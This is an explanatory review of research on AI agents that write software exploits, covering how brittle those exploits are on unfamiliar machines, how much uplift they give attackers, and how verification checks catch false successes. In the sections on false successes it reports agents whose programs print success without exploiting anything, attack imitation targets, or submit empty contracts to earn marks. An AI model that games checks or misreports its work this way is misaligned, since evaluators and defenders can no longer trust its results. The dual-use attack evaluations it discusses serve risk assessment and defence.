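# How well AI-written exploits work outside the environment they were built for, and what that means for estimates of attacker uplift

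## Why an exploit can work on one machine and fail on another

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's security rules forbid, such as running code without permission. Until recently, specialists wrote the harder ones. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, look at the results and try again, now write working exploits for browser engines and Android phones. Researchers mostly demonstrate this on machines set up for the purpose. Attackers' targets run other software versions with other settings, and often have more defences switched on. Brittleness is the tendency of an exploit to fail when its environment differs from the one where it was developed. It matters for any estimate of how much AI helps attackers, because an exploit that works only in the environment where an agent wrote it doesn't help an attacker break into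 other machines.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security rules. Official definitions are broader. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines it in *Vulnerability* as a "set of conditions or behaviors" that allows a violation of a security policy, and lists configuration choices and changes in the environment among the causes. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures in its glossary entry, *vulnerability*. Exploits mostly concern flaws in code, but whether a particular machine is vulnerable can depend on how its owner set it up. CERT/CC therefore distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. For example, Windows 10 might have a flaw that needs an unusual setting, and a server running Windows 10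 without that setting would be unaffected.

A proof of concept is an input meant to show that a vulnerability is real, often by making the program crash. This can fall far short of an exploit, because a crash shows only that the program did something its developers never intended, and an attacker usually needs it to do something specific. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It marks 16 points of progress, from reaching the faulty code, through a crash and partial control inside the engine's protective boundary, to running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley criticize many earlier tests for counting a crash as success. CERT/CC uses the word "exploit" more broadly, to include software that only demonstrates that a vulnerability exists. The narrower sense is better for estimating risk, because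 an attacker who can only crash a program may do some damage but can't yet use the flaw to steal anything.

A known vulnerability, or N-day, has a public fix that many machines may not have installed. The fix also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an agent write Android exploits from public fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of Android's operating system. Across eight pairings of a vulnerability with a phone model, the median wait before the fix reached Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 was 181 days. The median excludes pairings where no fix arrived during the study, so the typical wait is probably longer.

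Known vulnerabilities also suit researchers, who can compare the flawed version of a program with the fixed one. ExploitBench, *Aftershock* and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) all rely on such vulnerabilities. *ExploitGym* gave agents 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each task starts from an input that already triggers the flaw, so an attacker without such an input has more to do.

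### What an exploit depends on

Many of the flaws in these tests are errors in handling memory, such as a program writing past the end of the space it set aside for some data. The effect depends on what is in the neighbouring memory, which differs between machines. An exploit for such a flaw therefore relies on details of one machine. On a machine where those details are different, the exploit may do nothing or crash the program.

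The environment is everything about the target that can affect the exploit, and the software version is the most obvious part of it. A new release moves code and data around even when the flaw remains. Wang and colleagues observe that changing the version or configuration can alter the Linux kernel so much that each build needs its own exploit strategy. The environment can also change while the program stays the same, because the program relies on libraries that other people update. Lee and Brumley froze every such component at the date of their experiment because an exploit that worked one day might otherwise fail the next.

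Build options matter because the same source code can produce quite different programs. One V8 flaw in ExploitGym came with a test input that crashed the engine only in a debug build, which contains extra internal checks for developers. In the release build, the same input gave a harmless error message. Someone who tried only that input on the release build would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was harmless, but the agent eventually wrote an exploit for that build with several defences off. Wang and colleagues also had to change the builds of their ordinary programs. The original builds contained checks that halted the program at the first memory error, which would have stopped any exploit, so they rebuilt the programs without those checks.

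Whether an attacker can reach a flaw depends on the machine's configuration. Shehada and Qian started with 152 Linux vulnerabilities that had passed a check for the faulty code in an Android kernel. Their agent triggered 38 from an ordinary app. Permission restrictions blocked over 60% of the remaining 114, and roughly another 20% needed a kernel feature that was switched off.

Differences in hardware and timing are harder to see. Some exploits depend on a race, in which two operations run at almost the same moment and the flaw causes harm only if they finish in a particular order. That order depends on the processor and on whatever else the machine is doing. For one vulnerability, the agent produced a working exploit on a Pixel 10 but could not do so on a Pixel 9, which Shehada and Qian attribute to differences in timing and scheduling. Packaging can also matter. Another exploit gained full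 control when launched from a developer's command line, but stopped working once the agent turned it into an ordinary app, because the change rearranged its memory.

Some exploits are less sensitive to differences between machines. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits for security testers, reserves its top grade for exploits that never crash the target. Its examples are mostly attacks that get a program to accept a command or database query it should have refused, and these depend much less on where things sit in memory. Under Metasploit's guidance, typical memory-corruption exploits should not receive the top grade. The findings from V8 and the Linux kernel concern the more sensitive kind of exploit, so they are not a measure of how AI-written exploits behave against, say, web applications.

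Mitigations are built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. A stack canary is a secret value that guards the record of where a function should return. If the value has changed, the program can detect that something has overwritten its memory. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so that damage inside it does not spread to the rest of the machine. V8 has a sandbox around part of its own memory, and Android puts each app in one. These defences are part of a test's environment, and agents succeed less often when they are on. The environment also includes any defenders. A person or a monitoring system may notice an attack that would have gone through on an unattended test machine.

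### Four failures that people call unreliability

Larch, an imaginary file server, has a known vulnerability in version 4.2 that version 4.3 fixes. An AI agent spends a day with a test machine running version 4.2 and reports an exploit that reads a file only the administrator should be able to read.

The exploit may never have worked as claimed. Perhaps someone set the file's permissions wrongly and any user could have read it, or the agent found a copy of the contents in a log. To check, a tester should run the exploit on a fresh machine that the agent has never touched, with a new secret in the file. The tester should also run it against version 4.3. If it still reads the file there, it isn't using the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit. It may be using another flaw, which would still matter to Larch's owners, but the original claim would be false.

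All three research teams built checks of this kind. Shehada and Qian ran each exploit with a fresh secret on a separate virtual machine that the agent couldn't access, then had a second AI model review whether the exploit used the right vulnerability. Wang and colleagues also required a captured secret but didn't consider it sufficient, and had an AI judge read the record of the agent's work. Lee and Brumley distrusted AI judges and instead used random values that changed with every attempt. At the crash stage, they also compared the program's behaviour with that of the fixed version.

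Suppose the Larch exploit passes. The tester then restores the same machine to its starting state ten times and runs the unchanged exploit once each time. It works seven times, so its run-to-run reliability, the share of repeated trials in which an unchanged exploit succeeds in an unchanged environment, is 70%. The machine's specification stayed the same, but address randomisation and timing varied between runs. In Shehada and Qian's experience, reliability depends mostly on whether the exploit has to win a race and whether it can safely try again after losing one. They also ran each exploit ten times, and the number of successes ranged from one to ten. Ten runs can distinguish a reliable exploit from one that rarely works, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Seven successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

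Next the tester copies the exploit unchanged to a second machine, which also runs Larch 4.2, but built by a different supplier with different options. An exploit transfers if it works unchanged in a new environment. One failed run would not prove that this exploit doesn't transfer, because it fails three times in ten even on its home machine. Five failures in a row would be good evidence, because that would happen only about once in 400 sets of five runs if the exploit were as reliable on the second machine as on the first. Before attributing the failures to the exploit, the tester has to confirm that the second machine is vulnerable. Results from one extra machine are little guide to others, so a useful transfer rate needs a range of machines, preferably ones the tester picked before seeing any results.

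Adaptation means that a person or AI agent modifies an exploit until it works in a new environment. For example, if the exploit fails every time on the second machine, a tester can give an agent a copy of that machine and ask it to make the exploit work. If the agent gives up, that is a failure of adaptation, separate from the exploit's failure to transfer. Transfer depends on the exploit and the two machines, while adaptation also depends on the agent, its budget and what it can see of the target. A better model can therefore change the result of an adaptation test even if the exploit and machines stay the same. A failure may also reflect only the budget. When Shehada and Qian's agent failed to produce a verified exploit in the first place, it was usually because it had reached its $1,250 spending limit.

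Researchers don't always distinguish transfer from adaptation. *Aftershock* describes its tests on newer kernels as a measure of transferability, but the agent had the new kernel's source code and a machine to practise on, and was free to rewrite the exploit. By the definitions here, those tests measure adaptation, not how often the original exploits would have worked unchanged. Whether an attacker needs an exploit to transfer depends on the target. An attacker who can obtain the same phone or download the same server program can take time to adapt the exploit, but one who cannot see or copy the target machine's setup may need it to work unchanged.

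Metasploit's grades show that the confusion is older than AI. They combine crash risk, dependence on a specific version and success rate in a single scale. That may be convenient for a security tester choosing a tool, but it doesn't help much in working out why an exploit failed, because a low grade can mean either that the exploit fails half the time on common machines or that it works only once the user has configured it for a specific machine.

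### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI, compared with the same attacker using other available means. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it with at least three conditions: people working without AI but with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their uplift ratio is

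U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI).

A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly describes uplift studies as controlled trials that compare AI with existing tools such as internet search.

Suppose that an attacker with the agent gets into 30 of 100 vulnerable Larch servers. If the same attacker could have got into 25 with an exploit already on the internet, the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it is 1.2. If the attacker would have managed only 3 without AI, the ratio is 10. If the attacker would have managed none, the ratio has no finite value, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has let someone do something they could not do before. The success rate with the agent is 30% in all three cases. The ratio needs to be reported with the absolute numbers,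 because going from 1 server in 1,000 to 10 also gives a ratio of 10.

ExploitGym, ExploitBench and *Aftershock* measure agents working alone, which is one of the three conditions and cannot give an uplift figure without a human baseline. The closest thing to a baseline in *Aftershock* is a check for earlier exploits. Shehada and Qian's agent produced 17 verified exploits, and someone had already published exploits for seven of the vulnerabilities involved. The agent could not look these up, but an attacker could have. It is hard to say how much this lowers the uplift, because some of the published exploits come from kernelCTF, Google's programme for exploits of the ordinary Linux kernel, and an attacker would still have had to adapt those to Android.

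The success rate depends on which vulnerabilities are counted. Those 17 exploits are 45% of the 38 vulnerabilities that the agent could trigger and 11% of the 152 that it tried to trigger. Neither figure measures how many phones an attacker could get into, which also depends on how many people run the affected versions and how the exploit reaches them. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to set out the whole sequence of steps in an attack and the assumptions behind it. The Android tests, for instance, start with the malicious app already installed on the phone, but a real attacker would first have to get it there.

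## Three views of what brittleness means for risk

Anyone who estimates what attackers could do from test results has to decide how much to lower the estimate for brittleness. Some security researchers would lower it a lot. Others would lower it very little, because an agent whose exploit fails can write another one. Still others think the published tests don't support either a large or a small reduction. Few of these researchers set out a complete argument, and several make points that support more than one view.

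### Brittleness as a limit on uplift

The argument for a large discount begins with how much test machines differ from the machines attackers target. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to roughly 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model managed two in several hundred attempts. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", but treats the restricted release as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long wanted.

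Soutar, in *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"*, correctly objected that Anthropic had switched off the browser's sandbox and removed its other layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they explain that the exploits ran against a stand-in for one Firefox process. In another footnote, they say they expect that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break two of their other exploits "for boring reasons".

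Soutar's objection gives more reason to doubt the figure of 181 than to doubt the model's ability. Carlini and colleagues also report a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes. They withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could not check the strongest result. For exploits like this, they published only cryptographic fingerprints, which can later prove that Anthropic had certain files but don't reveal their contents.

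Davi Ottenheimer, another critic, made a related complaint about Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares the model with defenders. People had checked only 1,752 of the 23,019 vulnerabilities the model had reported. About 91% of those checked were real, so the total is uncertain, but the complaint gives little reason to think that most of the reports are false.

The next premise is that attackers often lack a copy of the target. Writing an exploit involves running it, seeing what went wrong and changing it, which is much easier with the program's source code and a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs). In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used an AI agent to move one of their own exploits from one model of industrial controller to another, without source code or a debugger on the device. They succeeded, but a researcher repeatedly had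 to steer the agent out of dead ends. Forescout at least had a controller to test on, whereas an attacker targeting a company's in-house software may have only the live system.

Testing an exploit on the target is risky for an attacker, because a failed memory exploit often crashes the program and someone may investigate. Forescout's agent permanently disabled the controller when the researchers asked it to extend the working exploit. Forescout therefore advises owners of such equipment to watch for repeated crashes, since AI-written exploits may be easy to notice. But the controller was in a lab. An attacker who broke a spare one would have lost the price of the hardware and alerted no one, so the episode is better evidence that failures damage equipment than that they expose attackers.

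If fixing a brittle exploit takes an expert, the agent mostly helps experts, who need it least. Forescout acknowledges that its researcher, working without the agent, might have done the initial job faster and more cheaply and left the controller working. Attackers also have easier routes into industrial equipment, such as sending it ordinary engineering commands, so even a reliable exploit might add little.

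Forescout tested about 50 models between February and April 2025 and found that they needed a lot of guidance to write an exploit, and that their confident wrong answers could mislead novices. Later evidence weakens this part of the argument. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had complete, working ones by morning. The engineers had colleagues who knew how to set up the tests, which a novice criminal may not have, but they did not need to steer the model.

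Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, comes to a similar conclusion without relying on brittleness. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity found that attackers exploit AI-discovered vulnerabilities at about the same rate as others. Garrity thinks AI is, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The count is weak evidence about AI-written exploits in either direction, because it goes by who found the flaw and so misses attackers who use an agent to exploit a flaw that a person discovered.

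Forescout has the best evidence for this view but also concedes the most. It expects the cost and expertise needed to move exploits between related devices to fall, perhaps substantially, and it tells owners not to dismiss a flaw merely because exploiting it looks hard today. It found that once the agent could run any code at all on the second controller, further variants took minutes. Its claim is about difficult embedded devices and the models of early 2026, and Forescout gives no reason to expect the limit to last.

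### Brittleness as the price of another try

The fullest version of the opposite argument comes from the security researcher Sean Heelan's January 2026 essay, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan treats writing an exploit as a search. Money can buy progress in a search if an agent can explore without human help and can check quickly and accurately whether it has succeeded. Exploit development usually meets both conditions. The target program is easy to set up on a test machine, and the check is whether running the exploit lets you do something that is supposed to be forbidden. A failed attempt uses some tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and nobody outside the lab sees it. Heelan thinks we should start assuming that a group's ability to develop exploits will soon depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs.

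To test this, Heelan gave agents a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, in a small JavaScript interpreter called QuickJS. The agents faced six scenarios with different goals and defences. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six, and those on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. The hardest scenario took about three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents working on it at the same time. As the tasks got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan's budget ran out while the models were still making progress.

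Some of Heelan's restrictions bear directly on brittleness, including a ban on hardcoded memory offsets and a requirement that the exploit work when memory starts in an unknown state. The essay gives no results from other machines, but the agents' success under these restrictions suggests that brittleness depends partly on what researchers ask for, since an agent that only has to succeed once on one machine has little reason to write a more robust exploit.

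In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a V8 flaw from ExploitBench. The publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. They concede that this reliability matters, because an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit. We can't infer from one case how often agents write exploits this reliable.

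The argument also works only if adapting an exploit costs less than building it. The main support for this comes from Shehada and Qian, whose agent adapted all of its finished Android exploits to newer or neighbouring kernel versions, at median costs of about a tenth of the original or less. If that holds generally, an attacker with a hundred slightly different targets needs one hard search and 99 easy ones.

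Mathias Payer extends the argument from differences between machines to defences in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026). Payer argues that agents "render tedious mitigations useless" because an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself until it gets past them. In 2025, Payer writes, people mostly asked chatbots to read code and got back reports of flaws that often could not be reproduced, whereas agents can now run their attempts and learn from the results. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity, but gives no measurements and doesn't specify which mitigations are tedious.

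Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) separates network and account controls that only make an attack tedious from those that an attacker can't get past through patience alone. The first group includes rate limits, unusual port numbers, login codes sent by text message and extra machines to pass through. Anthropic expects these to be much less effective against an attacker with unlimited patience. It prefers the second group, which includes credentials tied to a piece of hardware and having no connection between two machines.

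It is harder to say which of the defences built into software are friction. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recommend hardware shadow stacks, which keep a protected record of where functions should return, as a mitigation that can rule out whole classes of exploit. Heelan's hardest scenario had a hardware shadow stack switched on, and GPT-5.2 found a way round it. As Heelan stresses, the agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers do, rather than finding a general way to break any of them.

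The answer may also depend on where the attempts take place. Address randomisation only slows down an agent that can crash its own test machine a thousand times while looking for a way around it, but it may stop an attacker who has to guess and has only one chance.

Retrying also costs money. Shehada and Qian's median successful exploit cost $321, but each success cost $1,692 once they counted failed runs and the screening of candidates. Xiao and colleagues had Mythos Preview write eight exploits for known Windows vulnerabilities at about $2,000 each. They conclude that one person without special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their own figures are higher, at $15,700 for the eight Windows exploits and roughly 12 hours for a similar Firefox set. That is still much cheaper than weeks of an expert's time. They concede that an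 attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Heelan goes further and concedes that an agent can do its searching in advance only if it can find the whole solution offline. Getting into a network, moving around inside it, keeping access and stealing data all require some searching on the victim's machines, where one wrong action can lock the attacker out for good. Heelan says the QuickJS experiments provide less information about those tasks. Because the tasks include breaking in with an exploit, the concession covers part of exploitation itself, and it is close to the central premise of people who think brittleness limits uplift.

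Heelan suggests that companies selling agents that can run production networks unattended would be an early sign that agents can handle such work, because an agent that deletes a customer's live database also can't try again. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

### Why current tests may not decide it

Lee and Brumley attribute each of their main results to the combination of a model and an environment, not to the model alone. In their view, a test that switches off a defence such as the V8 sandbox measures a different capability from one that leaves it on. If they are right, nobody can estimate the success rate with defences on by applying a standard reduction to the rate with defences off. The software around the model also matters. One public model reached arbitrary code execution only when it ran through its developer's own command-line tool.

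ExploitBench keeps the defences on, but it still tests agents in a chosen environment. The agent practises on the vulnerable V8 build, knows exactly how the grader will launch the program, and can submit as many attempts as its turn limit allows. Once it has demonstrated a capability, it keeps the credit even if a later attempt fails. This is a sensible way to measure how far an agent can get, but it can't show how well an exploit would work on the first attempt against an unfamiliar machine, which is the other two camps' main disagreement.

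The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, has the same difficulty at the scale of a network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts, so the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

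Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is very weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

Testing without defenders makes agents look more dangerous than they would be in practice, while testing with small budgets makes them look less dangerous. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Heelan is confident about where things are heading but agrees that tests on old vulnerabilities and artificial puzzles reveal little about hard targets. Heelan asks AI companies to use a very large number of tokens attacking something like Firefox, and to publish both that number and how many exploits resulted, even if there were none. In the July 2026 review *Cyber-Capable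 AI Agents*, Siddik adds that benchmarks differ too much in their tasks, supporting software and definitions of success to be compared directly, and that even together they do not estimate real-world risk.

People who hold this view still see value in the tests. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and Lee and Brumley call exploit writing against hardened targets an emerging capability. Results like these set a lower bound on capability but don't show how far above it the true level is.

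The weakness of this position is that it can apply to any test, because no set of test machines will include every target. It also gives little help to defenders, who must decide now how fast to install updates. It becomes useful only when the people who hold it can say which missing condition would change the estimate, and by how much.

### The cruxes

Part of the disagreement is about whether the reported successes are real. If many of the exploits relied on shortcuts in the test, the success count everyone is arguing over is inflated. But some problems that make a test result invalid matter less to an attacker than to a researcher. For instance, an exploit that uses a different flaw from the one assigned may still be usable.

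The disagreement also depends on how much the standard defences reduce exploits' success rates. Both sides expect success rates to fall when researchers switch defences on, so a fall alone wouldn't show which side is right. They differ over what should happen if the researchers then leave the defences on and raise the budget. If defences are friction, successes should return as spending rises, whereas if they are barriers, the success rate should level off however much anyone spends.

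The effort needed to adapt an exploit matters in a similar way. Forescout seems to disagree with Shehada and Qian about how much is needed, but their studies differed in almost everything that could affect it. Shehada and Qian's agent had the kernel's source code and a more recent model, while Forescout's had a closed device and an older model. To separate the effect of the target from that of the model, someone would have to run the same model on both kinds of target, or two models on the same target. Neither study measured the effort needed when the attacker has no copy of the target, which is the result that matters most.

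People also disagree, often without saying so, about how brittle human-written exploits are by comparison. If moving to a new machine halves the success rate of both AI-written and human-written exploits, the number of successful attacks also halves, but the uplift ratio stays the same. Brittleness lowers the ratio only if AI-written exploits lose a larger share of their successes, or if human experts are better at repairing their own.

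The cost of failure probably matters most, because it determines whether trying again is possible at all. Suppose that each attempt on a live target succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the attack for good with probability q, perhaps because the defenders notice and block the attacker. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting in is then

P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q).

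Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of working (p) and each failure has some chance of ending the attack (q). If q is 0, an attacker who keeps trying always gets in eventually. The chance of getting in falls to 81% if q is 10%, and to 46% if q is 50%. If every failure ends the attack, the chance is 30%, and brittleness limits the attacker as much as it can.

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of working. That is reasonable for an exploit that depends on lucky timing, or one that the agent has revised since the last failure. But an unchanged exploit written for the wrong version will fail every time, and repeating it only gives the defenders more chances to notice. On a phone that the attacker can buy, nearly all failures can happen in private, so q is close to 0. On a closely watched network that nobody outside can copy, q could be close to 1. Someone could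 consistently believe that brittleness is a minor obstacle in the first case and a serious one in the second.

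## How many claimed successes are real exploits

An exploit has to work somewhere before we can ask how well it works elsewhere. Several groups of researchers have rechecked apparent successes and found that many never worked. The share of false successes varies widely and seems to depend at least as much on how the test defines success as on the model.

### Programs that announced their own success

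In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) built PoC-Gym, a system in which AI agents write proof-of-concept exploits for known vulnerabilities in Java software. They tested it on 20 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download.

In the basic version of the test, an attempt passed if the program ran without errors and printed a line saying that it had demonstrated the vulnerability. The model had written the program, including the code that decided whether to print that line. In a stricter version, the researchers gave the model up to five suspected routes through the software to the flaw, and a program also had to reach the end of its route. Afterwards they traced which code each passing program had run and compared it with the known location of the flaw. The results,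 out of 20 vulnerabilities, were:

| Model | Passed basic test | Of those, reached the real flaw | Passed stricter test | Of those, reached the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The smallest model did slightly better than the other two on the basic test, but it was clearly the worst once the researchers checked whether the programs had reached the real flaw. The stricter test cut total passes from 52 to 31, while passes that reached the real flaw fell only from 22 to 21, so 20 of the 21 passes it removed were false.

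Reaching the faulty code isn't the same as exploiting it. When the researchers read the programs themselves, they judged 71.5% invalid. Unfortunately, the paper is inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. The abstract says they inspected both successful and failed attempts, but the discussion says that 71.5% of the successful exploits were invalid. If the discussion is right, the automatic test overstated the number of real successes by a factor of about 3.5. If the figure includes failed attempts, the factor is probably smaller. It is safer to rely on the table, where 40 of the 83 passes, or 48%, never reached the flaw. (The paper gives 44%, perhaps because it counts programs rather than vulnerabilities.)

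The agents writing the exploits were only partly responsible for this. An AI model had also written the vulnerability descriptions they worked from, and a quarter of those descriptions had nothing to do with the real flaw.

Gezgin and colleagues sort the false successes into four kinds. Suppose the task is to read a forbidden file on Larch, the imaginary file server. The agent's program might report success without checking whether the file had opened, print the expected contents without getting them from Larch, or read a file open to any user and call that a break-in. Or the agent might write a small imitation of Larch with the same flaw and attack that. Something similar happened with a Java library for unpacking archives. The agent's program was useless to an attacker because it never called the library. It unpacked an archive with its own code, created the file that would prove the attack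 had worked, and then reported that the file existed.

### The choice of checker

*Ulysses* (2026) warns that a model allowed to judge its own exploit can claim success without evidence. One response is to have other models judge the exploit. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the public entry for a known vulnerability, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and writes a second program to verify that the exploit worked. At each stage, a separate critic model reads the record of the work and rejects anything that looks wrong or fake. The system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

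The researchers chose the critics by comparing several models' verdicts with their own. They first had several models write exploits and checked the results by hand. The best of these models wrote 13 valid exploits out of what appear to be 27 claimed successes. As a critic of exploits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too lenient and accepted nearly all of them. OpenAI's o3 rejected correct exploits and gave too much weight to code formatting. The researchers chose o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for this role. For reviewing the verifying programs, however, o3 was the only candidate that caught subtle errors. The measured success rate for the same set of exploits could therefore have been much higher or lower, depending on which model checked them.

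One early verifying program looked only for the name of an expected error in the exploit's output, so an exploit could have passed just by printing that name. After criticism, the revised program also checked that the software version was vulnerable and that the error came from the right file.

Ullah and colleagues also tested the system without its critics on 15 vulnerabilities that the full system had reproduced consistently, and it correctly reproduced only eight. They report that false reproductions rose by 47%, which probably means that the other seven passed the remaining automatic check without being real. The critics were better at catching fakes than at getting agents to replace them with real ones. When an agent couldn't install the real software, it sometimes built a simplified substitute, and five rounds of feedback did not fix the problem.

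The figure of 428 is the number of results the critics accepted, so it is hard to say how far to trust it. An earlier version of the paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), reports a manual check of 50 successes and 50 failures but gives no rate of false success. The critics rejected good work more often than they accepted bad work, so the count could be too low. It could also be too high, because the system had up to three runs at each vulnerability, and each extra run gave a fake another chance to be accepted. If a critic wrongly accepts one fake in ten, its mistakes are independent, and an agent submits three fakes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

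Scoring rules can encourage fake exploits even without an AI judge. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. An early version gave 30% of the marks to any exploit that compiled, and agents earned those marks by submitting empty contracts. The benchmark now gives no credit unless the exploit extracts measurable value.

### Code that runs without doing anything

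In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) verified their results by hand. They screened 20 agents on three vulnerabilities, then tested the best three on 80 vulnerabilities in web software, running each agent with three models.

In one part of the test, the agent received the exact location of the flaw and a working copy of the software, and had to write a proof of concept. The best combination, the OpenHands agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote proofs of concept that ran without errors for 70% of the vulnerabilities but triggered the flaw for only 21%. Counting clean runs as successes would overstate the result more than threefold.

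This factor varied a lot between agents. When using GPT-4.1, CAI, an agent built for security work, wrote programs that ran for only 25% of the vulnerabilities, but triggered the flaw for 20%. OpenHands wrote programs that ran for almost three times as many vulnerabilities as CAI, but the two agents triggered the flaw nearly equally often.

The agents also had to do the whole job, including setting up the software, from source code and a description. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 10% of vulnerabilities at the first try and 22.5% within three. It reproduced 63% of the flaws in JavaScript libraries, where setup meant little more than installing a package, but none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to services with several parts, which needed a database, the right configuration and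 often a login. They had also barred the agents from using a browser, so the agents could not log in as a person would. The agent did reproduce 60% of the service flaws that trick a logged-in user's browser into sending an unwanted request.

Ullah and colleagues also found that success varied by type of software. Their system reproduced 73% of vulnerabilities in libraries and frameworks, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs.

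Failures to set up the software don't inflate the success count, and they aren't evidence that exploits are brittle, because there was no working exploit to test elsewhere. They may make attackers look less capable than they are, since someone attacking a live website doesn't have to build it first, although building a copy to practise on would involve the same difficulties.

### Targets that only look vulnerable

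Sometimes a real exploit fails because the target isn't vulnerable. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025, *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*) used AI models to reproduce 71 of 102 known vulnerabilities inside containers, which are isolated packages of software and settings. One exploit was for sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator. It failed on Debian 11, a version of Linux, even though the version number of Debian's sudo was in the vulnerable range. Debian had added the fix to its older copy instead of moving to the newer release, so the number no longer showed whether the flaw was there. The researchers had to install an unpatched version from sudo's developers to get a vulnerable target.

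A tester who trusted the version number would have wrongly recorded the exploit as brittle. The same error inflates estimates of how many machines are at risk, since a count based on version numbers will include machines that are already safe.

Two other cases from the study show that an exploit may work even when testing doesn't confirm it. An exploit for an encryption library worked, but the automatic tests missed it because the program read memory it shouldn't have without producing any visible output. The researchers confirmed it with a tool that detects memory errors. Another flaw, in a widely used download library, exists only in builds that use a particular Apple component. The researchers couldn't make such a build in their containers, so they never learned whether the exploit worked. Lotfi and colleagues also found that a model could "simulate" success even when they required explicit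 checks, so a person sometimes had to review the code.

### Older tests and a repeat

A working exploit can also overstate a model's ability if the model is repeating a solution from its training data. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) took five exercises from a public set of security labs and replaced the variable and function names with meaningless labels. None of the five models they tested solved any of the altered exercises, though some may have solved two of the originals. Either the models relied on meaningful names or they had seen the exercises before.

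We can learn very little about current models from this study. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, which usually made only one or two mistakes per attempt, and the models revised their code using another model's advice rather than the results of running it. But memorisation is still a concern when researchers use public exercises.

Forescout tested roughly 50 models in 2025. On two tasks that involved finding a flaw in a short piece of code, 48% of the models failed the first and 55% failed the second. On two exploit-writing tasks, 66% failed the easier one and 93% failed the harder one. The successful exploits often included human repairs. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a setting wrong, and the researchers corrected it without telling the model and counted the exploit as working.

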